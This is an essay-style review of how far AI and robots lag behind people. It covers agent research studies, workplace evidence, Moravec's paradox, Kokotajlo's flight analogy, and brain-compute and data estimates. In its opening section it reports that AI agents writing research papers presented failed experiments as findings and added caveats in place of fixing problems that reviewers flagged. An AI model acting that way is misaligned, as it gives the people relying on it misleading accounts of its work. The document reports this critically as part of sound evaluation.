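In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents much less guidance. They took the main questions from two research papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for data tables is given unfamiliar data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

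The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty computing environments, although nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents began with sensible ideas, dropped them after small and inconclusive experiments, and presented the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly identified serious problems, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

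The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The study also had no human comparison group, and the original authors had worked on the questions for months. Lack of time or money probably doesn't explain the failures, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, and saw similar failures. Two papers are a small sample, and both models are old by the standards of the field. Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 percent of the Remote Labor Index projects, a fifth of Fable 5.2's score.

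OpenAI has much more data on its own staff. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) groups the tasks its researchers gave to AI agents by how long a person would have taken. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours "involved 1 or more interventions" by a person. Later accounts have often changed "involved" to "needed", which is a stronger claim, because a researcher may step in to save time when the agent would have succeeded anyway. The company says that agents still require significant steering, especially on complex tasks. The figure leaves out failed tasks, and another AI system decided which tasks had succeeded.

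The same data show that agents had taken over parts of the job. Researchers asked one another for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding its advice sessions. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. This fits the result of Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents could carry out experiments but made poor decisions about which to run or abandon.

More recent models have not clearly solved the problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but he defines AGI as matching most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

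### Ability, cost and workplace habits

Evidence from real work includes the interruptions and awkward cases that laboratory tests remove. It is less useful for measuring ability alone, because employers also consider price, law and convenience. A factory may leave a capable humanoid robot unused because a person is cheaper or because of safety concerns. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. A company may also pay for a poor robot because it wants publicity or experience.

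The Remote Labor Index avoids some of this by testing a model's ability without requiring anyone to hire it. Its figures show that a model able to complete some projects may still cost more than freelancers. If each attempt used the full $150 spending limit, Fable 5 would cost about $950 per acceptable project at a success rate of 15.8 percent, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers. At a success rate of 41.3 percent, the cost would be about $360. Many attempts cost less than the limit, but somebody would also have to check the work, and the automated judge's mistakes suggest that this needs a person.

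Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval's professional tasks, while AI's economic impact remained muted. Either the test misses important parts of those jobs or workplaces are slow to change, and the muted impact alone doesn't show which.

AI does not appear to be simply replacing freelancers. PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index* describes a survey in which 36.6 percent of digital freelancers said clients had asked them to fix or finish work produced by AI. More of them reported an increase in work over the past year than a decrease. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. The requests to fix or finish AI work are evidence that the models have limits and that clients still find their unfinished output worth having.

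### How far the two gaps match

The field evidence supports much of the objection that comparing specialised physical machines with a general mind is unfair. Both robots and AI systems do best when people have defined the task and prepared the materials, and worse when they have to handle unexpected conditions. A welding arm is superhuman only while the fixture holds the part in place. AI agents can run experiments faster than any researcher but have had trouble deciding which ones are worth running.

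General-purpose AI in late 2026 was closer to a human office worker than any general-purpose robot was to a human manual worker. Industrial robots gained their advantage by specializing in narrow tasks. Humanoid robots are meant to be more general, but so far they have done only a few simple tasks, at about half of human speed or less according to UBTech. Language models, by contrast, have improved across many tasks at once. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found broad, continuous gains and little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas.

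A physical version of the Remote Labor Index would test this properly. It would give one robot hundreds of manual jobs that customers had paid for, in their own homes and workshops. Holson has proposed a much smaller version, with 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do. They include hanging up a shirt that has a sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

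## Arguments from evolution

Holson chose tasks that any eight-year-old can do because such tasks have repeatedly been hard for robots. The best-known explanation is that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning has had hardly any time to evolve. If so, engineers should find eyes and hands harder to copy than logic. A rival argument is that evolution makes complicated designs even when simple ones would work, so the brain's complexity is little evidence that AI is hard to build.

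### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This claim became known as Moravec's paradox.

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how reasoning programs progressed faster than robots. By 1965, programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected their computers to cameras and robot arms. The reasoning programs performed about as well as first-year university students, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991, two desk-sized computers could play chess like one of the world's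 top 100 players if somebody typed in the moves, but a robot that found and moved ordinary chess pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

Moravec thought large parts of the brain had become very efficient at seeing and moving because our ancestors had depended on both for so long. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and we are not very good at it. William Shanks spent several years calculating π by hand to 707 digits, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits. Calculation seems harder to us than seeing because our brains are much worse at it.

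Moravec also included common sense among the things computers did badly, giving the example of a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Later writers often leave this out when they restate the paradox, and claim simply that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse. Moravec did not expect machines to reason well about everyday life until the 2030s, after robots had learned to perceive, move and simulate their surroundings.

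### Strength and skilled movement

Moravec's paradox is about skill rather than strength. Moravec thought better parts, such as lighter batteries, stronger magnets and composite materials, would give a robot roughly human weight, strength and endurance. Burden and colleagues collected figures that support this view, showing that electric motors produce far more power per kilogram than muscle.

Age alone can't make a trait hard to surpass, because evolution has had about as long to refine muscle as to refine the movements it produces, yet machines surpassed muscle first. A better explanation is that skilled movement depends on information. Engineers can get more force from a wider piston without knowing anything about the object it will push, whereas a robot that picks up a wet glass needs information about how glass, water and fingers behave. Moravec described the sensory and motor parts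 of the brain as storing a billion years of "experience about the nature of the world", and a system controlling a hand needs that kind of experience. With this amendment, Moravec's paradox helps explain why strong machines came so long before dexterous ones.

The evolutionary argument explains less of the delay in general intelligence. An AGI that only has to do cognitive tasks needs no hands, so if reasoning is easy for machines, we might expect such an AGI to have arrived early. Common sense could account for some of the delay, but much of common sense is recent. People cannot have evolved any knowledge of bicycles or antibiotics, although they may have evolved the ability to learn about them quickly.

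GPT-5's scores on the ten abilities fit the paradox quite well. The model did best at mathematics and at reading and writing, which are recent human inventions, and worst at storing long-term memories, which many animals can do. But there is far more text to learn from than records of touch or movement, and computers can check many mathematical answers automatically. The scores alone can't show whether the pattern comes from these differences or from the age of the skills.

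### Narayanan's critique

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026) that nobody has ever tested the paradox. Testing it would require rating how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines, then plotting one rating against the other. AI researchers have instead drawn their examples from tasks that interest them.

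Noughts and crosses is easy for both people and machines, so researchers have no reason to discuss it. Predicting hit songs and deciphering lost scripts are hard for both and attract little serious work. That leaves tasks such as playing football, which is much easier for people, and searching the web, which is much easier for machines.

This kind of selection alone could produce the paradox. Imagine 400 tasks, of which 100 are easy for both people and machines, 100 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people and 100 are easy only for machines. The correlation between human and machine difficulty is then zero. If researchers notice every task on which people and machines differ but only a tenth of the others, the correlation among the tasks they notice is −0.82. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how strong the real selection has been.

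Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec had praised programs such as STRIPS, which could plan how to stack blocks in the 1970s, but such programs worked only in narrow settings with completely specified rules. Reasoning about law or science also takes common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines, so reasoning in general can't be easy for them. Abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities it depends on.

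This is a good criticism of the popular version, but Moravec had conceded much of it. He called reasoning the "thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed it worked only because unconscious knowledge supported it. Narayanan and Moravec differ more over what limits machines. Narayanan suspects that the main limits are a lack of automatic checks and of knowledge about the world, neither of which has much to do with biology. Recent successes in mathematics, where a computer can check the proofs, fit his view.

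Computer vision is Narayanan's clearest counterexample. People used to cite it as a hard problem that illustrated the paradox, but object recognition improved dramatically around 2012, when researchers trained neural networks on graphics chips. Most of the scientific ideas behind this improvement were older than *Mind Children*. Narayanan warns that robotics could have a similar breakthrough, and that people who rely on the paradox would be unprepared for it.

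Moravec had expected perception to improve with faster computers, and the advance in vision is consistent with that. He was less accurate about the method, since in 1991 he listed neural networks among the fashions that produced simple demonstrations and then failed on real problems.

### What a fair test would need

The paradox is easiest to defend as a claim about human judgement. How hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation or engineering it needs, and people are especially likely to underestimate perception and movement. This claim does not require that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa.

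Some of the evidence for this does not depend on selective memory. The researchers who attached cameras and arms to computers in the 1970s chose their tasks before they knew the results, which shocked them. The chess robot is also a fairly clean comparison, because choosing a move and physically moving the piece are parts of the same game.

Researchers have already tested models on samples of office tasks that they chose in advance. On the Remote Labor Index, models were no more likely to fail at projects that took people longer. On METR's software tasks, models failed more often the longer the tasks took people. Neither result fits the popular version, which predicts that machines do better as tasks get harder for people. But time is only one measure of difficulty, and these samples include no physical work.

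A fairer test would select tasks before anyone had tried them on a machine, drawing them at random from a list that nobody compiled with AI in mind, such as diaries of how people spend their day. It would also need a good measure of how hard each task is for people. The age at which children master a task might work better than the effort adults report, because adults have had years of practice at everyday tasks such as folding towels. For machines, testers could compare success rates after a fixed amount of training and engineering.

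Testing the evolutionary explanation would require biologists to estimate the age of each ability without knowing how well machines perform it. The analysis would also have to control for how much training data exists for each ability and whether a computer can check the results. Otherwise, a finding that supports Moravec might only reflect that there is much more written text than recorded data about touch.

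### Kokotajlo's birds and aeroplanes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo criticised the common argument that advanced AI must be far away because the brain has an important property that nobody can reproduce and that took evolution a long time to develop.

He imagines the same argument about flying machines in the late nineteenth century. An optimist predicts that people will fly soon after engines produce as much power for their weight as a bird's muscles. A sceptic answers that birds flap, steer without crashing and soar long distances in ways that nobody understands, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them. People did not understand how birds did these things, but they still flew soon after engines became powerful enough.

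Kokotajlo's first premise is that evolution tends to produce complex, efficient brains even if larger, simpler ones would be just as capable. A brain ten times larger would use far more energy, restrict movement and make birth even harder. A much longer childhood would let an animal learn more, but predators would have longer to catch it, so instincts are often safer than learning. Evolution tests millions of individuals anyway, so it can make many refinements without using extra resources. Some of the complexity may not serve intelligence, because a clever animal without instincts might have no interest in reproducing.

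If the premise is right, the brain would look much as it does whether AI is hard or easy to build. Bayes' rule shows why this matters. If C is the brain's complexity, then

odds that AI is hard, given C = earlier odds × P(C | hard) / P(C | easy)

If the probability of such complexity is 0.99 when AI is hard and 0.9 when it is easy, observing it raises the odds that AI is hard by a factor of only 1.1. If the two probabilities are equal, the odds don't change.

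A sceptic therefore has to show both that machines need this property and that engineers won't find a way to provide it soon after they have enough of the basic ingredients. Kokotajlo takes the basic ingredient for flight to be engine power for a given weight, and for AI he proposes the size of the neural network and the length of its training.

### Engine power and the first flights

To support the comparison, a research assistant collected the power and weight of early engines. The power-to-weight ratio improved over time, and people first flew at about the time engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo had guessed that this ratio was the important one before he saw the data, which makes the match more impressive. But the data are rough. Many of the steam engine figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, and the muscle figure comes from one species of bird.

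There is a good physical reason why power mattered. In level flight, an engine has to overcome drag, which equals the aeroplane's weight W divided by its lift-to-drag ratio R. If the aeroplane flies at speed v and its propellers turn a fraction η of the engine's power into useful thrust, the engine must supply

P = Wv / (ηR)

The Wright brothers' aeroplane of December 1903 weighed about 3,300 newtons with its pilot and flew at about 13.5 metres per second through the air. Assuming reasonable values of 7 for the lift-to-drag ratio R and 0.75 for the propeller efficiency η, it needed about 8,500 watts to stay in level flight, the steady output of some 113 labourers. The brothers' engine produced about 9,000 watts and weighed roughly 80 kilograms. An engine with a tenth of the power per kilogram would have weighed about 800 kilograms to produce the same power, more than twice as much as the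 aeroplane and pilot together.

The formula also shows that halving the lift-to-drag ratio doubles the power required, so a team with a stronger engine can use a worse wing. Kokotajlo expects larger networks and longer training to make AI easier to design in a similar way. He doesn't claim that enlarging a bad design will make it work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, for example, would not have flown even with an engine 100 times as powerful.

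Flight also required control, which the formula leaves out. Samuel Langley's aeroplane crashed on launch nine days before the Wrights flew, although its engine had more than three times as much power per kilogram as theirs. The Wrights had learned to control gliders before they added an engine. Kokotajlo argues that the decade of the first flight depended on engines, while insight and experiment determined who made it. This is plausible, but we can't tell from a single history how long other people would have taken to solve the problem of control.

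His own example of replacing insight with power went wrong for this reason. He imagined a craft with rotors so powerful that it could have a very simple shape, with a low centre of gravity to keep it upright. He later accepted that a low centre of gravity would not keep it upright, so the pilot would still have needed another way to keep it stable.

### Objections to the analogy

Success in flight was unusually easy to judge. Anyone watching could see whether a machine took off, stayed up and landed safely, and the Wrights could measure lift in a wind tunnel. General intelligence has no accepted test. Kokotajlo partly avoids this problem by discussing transformative AI, usually understood as AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He thinks powerful research tools could do this without matching people at everything. But the more his argument relies on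 such tools, the less it applies to AGI.

Aeroplanes still lack many of birds' abilities. Kokotajlo mentions energy efficiency and taking off from rough ground, and replies that useful aeroplanes did not need these. This is true partly because people built runways and fuel depots, much as factories build fixtures for robot arms. A machine that can do almost any cognitive task is more like a machine that can do everything a bird does, which nobody has built, than like an airliner. Moravec's argument applies best when a machine has to cope with the same conditions as an animal or person, and Kokotajlo's when people can change the conditions or accept a narrower machine.

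Another objection is that the analogy may assume that intelligence has a simple core, as flight does in the physics of lift and drag. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, which suggests that it isn't especially hard to discover, whereas human-level intelligence seems to have evolved only once. One possible reply is that many other species have parts of it. Dolphins, for example, can learn new games in minutes. But related species may have inherited these abilities from a common ancestor rather than evolving them separately.

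Complexity may also be useful in itself. *On Neuromechanical Approaches for the Study of Biological Grasp and Manipulation* (2017) suggests that the versatility roboticists admire in animals depends on complexities that engineers often try to avoid. If this is right, a simple hand might never be as versatile as a human one, however strong its motors. This is compatible with Kokotajlo's argument, since he only asks sceptics to show that the complexity is necessary instead of assuming it.

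Flight may be a favourable example. Electric motors outdid muscle in power per kilogram well before two-legged robots outran people in 2026. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) finds that legged robots are still significantly slower than animals, because at high speed small errors in estimating the body's position and the timing of each footfall quickly build up. Nuclear fusion is a less favourable example, because physicists have long known what temperatures and pressures it needs but nobody has built a commercial fusion power station. Kokotajlo calls flight only weak evidence and would like a study of whether it was typical.

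He applies his test to data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. In his view, a good sceptical argument would be that an AI system running a company must learn quickly, because the world changes and mistakes are expensive, and that larger networks won't learn quickly enough. He is not persuaded, and suggests that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight required a bird's energy efficiency, or that flight control would take decades to solve.

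Progress since 2021 partly supports him. Language models still train on far more text than any person could read, yet they can write software and help to prove major theorems. Long-term memory is a harder case for him, because Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI requires it. Under that definition, the only remaining question is how soon engineers can provide it.

### Evolution's head start

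Evolution has had a head start in running. Animals have gone through between 1,000 and 10 million times as many generations as robots, depending on the estimate. Nautilus' *Why Animals Run Faster than Robots* (2024) takes the upper figure from Burden and colleagues' comparison of running animals and robots.

The range is wide partly because it depends on what we count. If we assume 50 generations of robots, then 500 million years of animals that breed once a year contain 10 million times as many generations. The last 1.25 million years of human ancestors, at 25 years per generation, contain only 1,000 times as many.

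Generations are also a poor measure of design effort. Between one model and the next, a robot team can run thousands of simulations, borrow another team's motor, and deliberately correct a fault. Evolution has no foresight, and it selects for overall survival and reproduction, not just for running. In SciTechDaily, Burden says evolution has a "massive head start", but he predicts that robots will improve faster than animals did because evolution is undirected.

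The number of generations can be a misleading measure of the effort evolution takes. In *Gait-learning with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system* (2021), researchers bred simulated robots over many generations, with and without letting each one practise walking. With practice, the robots were as fast after 20 generations as the others were after 30, but this took 55,000 trials instead of 800.

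The researchers assumed that a physical robot would take four hours to build and 30 seconds to test. On that basis, the 550 robots that practised would have needed about 2,660 hours, compared with about 3,210 for the 800 that did not. Practice would therefore have saved about 17 percent of the time, despite requiring many more trials.

*The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2021) reports that, given the same computing time, evolution alone went through 199 generations, while evolution with learning produced only its first 100 robots and no offspring. The best of those 100 still scored 31.9, compared with 1.92 for the best robot from evolution alone.

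Animals do not genetically inherit what their parents learned, but engineers can give each new robot what earlier robots learned. *Lamarck's Revenge* (2023) simulated robots with this kind of inheritance and found the best designs much faster than without it, saving 16 generations in each run, or 2.24 million trials over 20 runs. Real robots are far more complicated than these simulated ones, and teams at rival companies may not share what they learn.

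## Estimates of the computing power, data and energy that human-level learning needs

Robots that inherit what earlier robots learned need fewer trials and therefore less computing time. General intelligence may have come late simply because people lacked the computing power, energy and data for it. Newcomen, by contrast, could already buy coal and metal when he built his engine in 1712. The first electronic computers did only a few thousand calculations a second, and hardly any text existed in a form they could read. A shortage of computing power explains the long wait before about 2020 quite well, but it probably doesn't explain what machines still lack. A shortage of data explains more of that, especially robots' limited skill with their hands.

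### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already programmed computers to do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A robot's vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

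10⁶ points × 10 times a second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions a second

Moravec reckoned that the brain was about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brought the total to 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The weak step in Moravec's estimate is scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. He scaled by volume, but by his own figures the brain has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by neurons would have given 10¹² instructions a second. As a check, he noted that Deep Blue did the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth might have seemed just as plausible.

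He had better evidence that faster computers made AI more capable. In vision research, a computer that did a million instructions a second could follow a white line, while one that did 100 million could follow a road. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-made descriptions of letter shapes at 10 million instructions a second, but could learn unusual typefaces from examples at 100 million.

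Moravec expected machines with enough power for human-like robots to become cheap in the 2020s. He doubted that anyone would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when there were so many people already. In a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer determined the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, he pointed out, a laboratory could speed up progress by firing most of its staff and buying supercomputers for the rest. AI companies have since spent far more than Moravec thought sensible. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025, cost about $490 million.

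### Carlsmith's four methods

Later estimates usually count FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as an addition or a multiplication) and FLOP/s (the number done each second). In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate it.

Carlsmith relies most on a method that adds up what the brain's parts do. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and a signal reaches each one about 0.1 to 2 times a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible.

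A second method, like Moravec's, scales up from a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate. Carlsmith gives it less weight because the retina may not be typical of the brain, and because nobody is sure exactly what the visual cortex does. Some newer models of retinal cells also point to higher estimates than Moravec's.

Physics may set an upper limit on the brain's computing power. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, and if every FLOP erases at least one bit, it can do at most that many FLOP/s. The remaining method starts from how much information the brain's parts exchange, but Carlsmith covers it only briefly.

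Joe Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He puts the chance that a computer needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 percent. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warns that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low estimates.

Many neuroscientists think such estimates leave out most of what neurons do. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) reports that an artificial network needs five to eight layers to reproduce the behaviour of a single biological neuron. The brain also releases slower-acting chemicals that change how whole regions respond, and ordinary artificial networks have no obvious equivalent. If this detail matters for thinking, 100 FLOP per signal may be far too low. But Carlsmith is estimating the computation needed to do the same tasks as the brain,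 which might be much less than a faithful copy of the brain would need.

FLOP/s is only one requirement. If each synapse stores about a byte, as Moravec assumed, a computer would need 100 million megabytes of memory to store as much as a brain does. It would also have to read that data from memory fast enough to keep its processors busy.

### Training runs compared with a human lifetime

A person takes a little over 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, to grow from a baby into a fully productive adult. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times as much. This ratio changes a great deal with the estimate of the brain's computing speed.

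| Assumed brain computation | FLOP in 10⁹ seconds | Grok 4's training in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10²² | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁶ | 5 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 10³⁰ | 0.0005 |

The figure for Grok 4 is rough because Epoch AI based it on vague public statements by xAI. Newer models may well have used more, since the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Companies also use many times as much computation on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

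If the brain does not do much more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, developers have already used more computation than a person does while growing up. In that case, computing power alone no longer explains any remaining gap between machines and people, and something else must be missing, such as better data, a better way of learning, or perhaps a theory.

A lack of computing power remains a good explanation for the earlier delay. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, reports that the training run that used the most computation in 2019 was for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. The run used about 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the central estimate for a human lifetime. Nobody in the 1960s or 1990s could have come near this, however good their ideas. Language models became broadly useful within a few years of developers passing 10²⁴ FLOP. This resembles the match between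 engine power and the first flights, but it is weaker evidence because we don't know exactly where the threshold is.

Even in 2020, Cotra doubted that one lifetime's computation would be enough. Several companies could already have paid for that much, 10²⁴ FLOP, and she thought one of them would have done so if it would produce a system that could transform the economy. She also cited a brief comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which human-made objects typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to produce as their natural counterparts. She guessed that, if a lifetime was the right guide at all, developers would have about an even chance of success with 1,000 lifetimes of computation, or 10²⁷ FLOP, which is twice what Grok 4 later used.

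### Adding evolution's search

A baby's brain is already the product of a very long search, so perhaps a fair comparison should include the computation that evolution used. Cotra estimated this by adding up the activity of all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons appeared, about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Most animals are tiny. She therefore assumed that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time, and that each did 10⁴ FLOP/s, about as much as a nematode worm:

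10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

This is 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4. Even if the largest training runs kept growing fivefold every year, they would take about 20 years to reach it. If machines need this much, a shortage of computing power could still explain every ability they lack.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists still higher estimates from other people, of 10⁴⁵ and 10⁶⁰ FLOP, for simulating the animals' surroundings as well as their brains. It also lists the objection that Earth may have been lucky. Only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone to make the estimate, so evolution may usually need far longer than it did here. Accounting for this could multiply the estimate by up to a million.

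But Cotra thought engineers could do much better than evolution. By her figures, AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than animals did in one second. It still learned to play a complicated game well, while the earliest animals with neurons probably resembled tiny jellyfish. Natural populations are also much larger than an efficient search would need, and an animal with good genes may die by accident. She estimated about a 10 percent chance that 10⁴¹ FLOP would not be enough.

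The design that evolution found for the brain has to fit into a genome of about 750 megabytes. This is enough for a rough wiring plan and some rules for learning, but far too little to record the strength of each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses. A short design can still take a very long time to find, so we can't infer from the genome's size how much searching engineers would have to do.

Language models may avoid part of that search because they learn from text written by people whose brains had already evolved. This is a reason to expect the true requirement to be much nearer a lifetime's computation than evolution's, but it is not a measurement, and the two estimates differ by a factor of 10^17.

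### Words heard and words read

Families differ a lot in how much they talk, but a child who hears 15,000 words a day hears about 55 million by the age of ten. Most leading AI companies no longer publish how much text they train their models on, but Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. Tokens are words or parts of words, and an English token averages about three-quarters of a word. At the English rate, Qwen3's training text comes to about 27 trillion words, roughly half a million times what the child hears by that age.

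Cotra's comparison makes the difference look much smaller because it assumes a person who reads nonstop for 32 years, taking in words faster than anyone does. OpenAI trained its 2020 model, GPT-3, on 300 billion tokens, which she equates on that assumption with about 100 lifetimes of experience.

The comparison is unfair to the models in one way, since they learn far more facts than any child, including tax law, organic chemistry and 20 programming languages. For a closer comparison, researchers in the BabyLM challenge have trained models on no more than 100 million words. The best of these models learned a good deal of English grammar but were far weaker than large models at most other things.

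Children also learn from more than words. Moravec's figures put each eye's output at about 10 million detections a second. If we count each as one bit, a four-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has received about 6 × 10¹⁴ bits through one eye. It takes almost the same number of bits to store 36 trillion tokens at 17 bits each, enough to tell about 130,000 different tokens apart. By this measure, a small child has had as much data as a large language model. However, successive images are nearly identical, so most of those bits add little. Children born blind also learn to talk and reason, which suggests that vision can't account for most of the difference.

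A child can also separate cause from coincidence by acting, for example by dropping a spoon repeatedly and watching it fall, while a model that only reads must rely on the experiments other people chose to describe. Developers now also train models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, which reduces this disadvantage in programming and mathematics, but much less in physical tasks such as housework.

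Finally, babies inherit some structure. Cotra suggests they may start with a rough sense of what faces look like, how languages work and how objects behave, whereas a language model starts with random numbers. The model's training therefore has to supply some of what a child gets from evolution, as well as what a child learns. A fairer test of learning would give something new to both an adult and a model that has finished training. By this standard, GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games.

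### Goldberg's robot data gap

Developers could train language models on trillions of words that people had already written for one another, and they got those words almost free. No comparable collection exists for movement. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. Llama 3's training data gives a similar figure. Meta trained the models on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take someone reading four words a second without stopping about 90,000 years.

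The largest robot dataset that Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data. People collected it by guiding robots by remote control through tasks such as folding a towel, while a computer recorded the camera images and the position of every joint. At that rate, he writes, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

He doesn't mean this as a forecast, and the rate depends on how many robots are working. A fleet of 100,000 robots running day and night would record 100,000 years of data in one year. The estimate also assumes that robots need as much data as language models do, and nobody knows whether that is true. They may need less if a model that has already learned about cups and tables from text and images can use that knowledge to handle them.

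Simulation can supply this much data. A computer that simulates 10,000 robots at ten times normal speed produces 100,000 years of practice in a year. Goldberg accepts that this works well for walking, flying and backflips, but thinks it fails for handling objects, because the result depends on tiny changes in shape and friction that programmers can't measure or model accurately. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

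Engineers can partly solve this problem by randomly varying the simulated friction, weights and sizes during training, so that the robot learns movements that still work when the simulation is slightly wrong. OpenAI used this method in 2019 to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, with about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The hand could solve a real cube, but it succeeded on only about one in five of the hardest scrambles.

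Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, which would be only a third of what he says robots need even if all of it were useful. Much of it shows people cooking, folding laundry or stacking cups. Recovering exact finger movements in three dimensions from a flat picture is very hard, and he doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. Brooks also objects that video doesn't record force. Fable 5.2's reported success with physical robots suggests that general training may carry over better than either man expected.

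Goldberg would rather collect data from robots already in commercial use. His company, Ambi Robotics, combines learning with conventional engineering, such as programs that use geometry to work out the joint angles a movement requires. Its machines sorted more than 100 million packages in four years and recorded 22 years of data, which helped the company develop a machine that stacks packages. He has a commercial interest in this argument, and sorting packages doesn't teach a robot other skills, such as buttoning a shirt. He agrees that general methods will eventually win, and mainly disputes how soon. In January 2026, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) still discussed the data shortage as the main reason why robots had not progressed as language models had.

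Strength came first partly because a hydraulic press needs no such data.

### Continual learning

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. During training, a program gives the model an example, measures the error in its answer and changes each weight slightly to reduce that error. The developer then ends training, tests the model and runs identical copies for users. The weights normally stay fixed after that, so a user's correction is lost when the conversation ends unless other software saves it as a note.

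One reason for fixing the weights is that new lessons can destroy old ones. University of Virginia School of Data Science's *Could the Human Brain Hold the Key to Energy-Efficient AI?* gives the example of a system that learns to recognise dogs, then learns a plant and forgets the dogs. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In its simplest form, each training step is

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the error on the new example)

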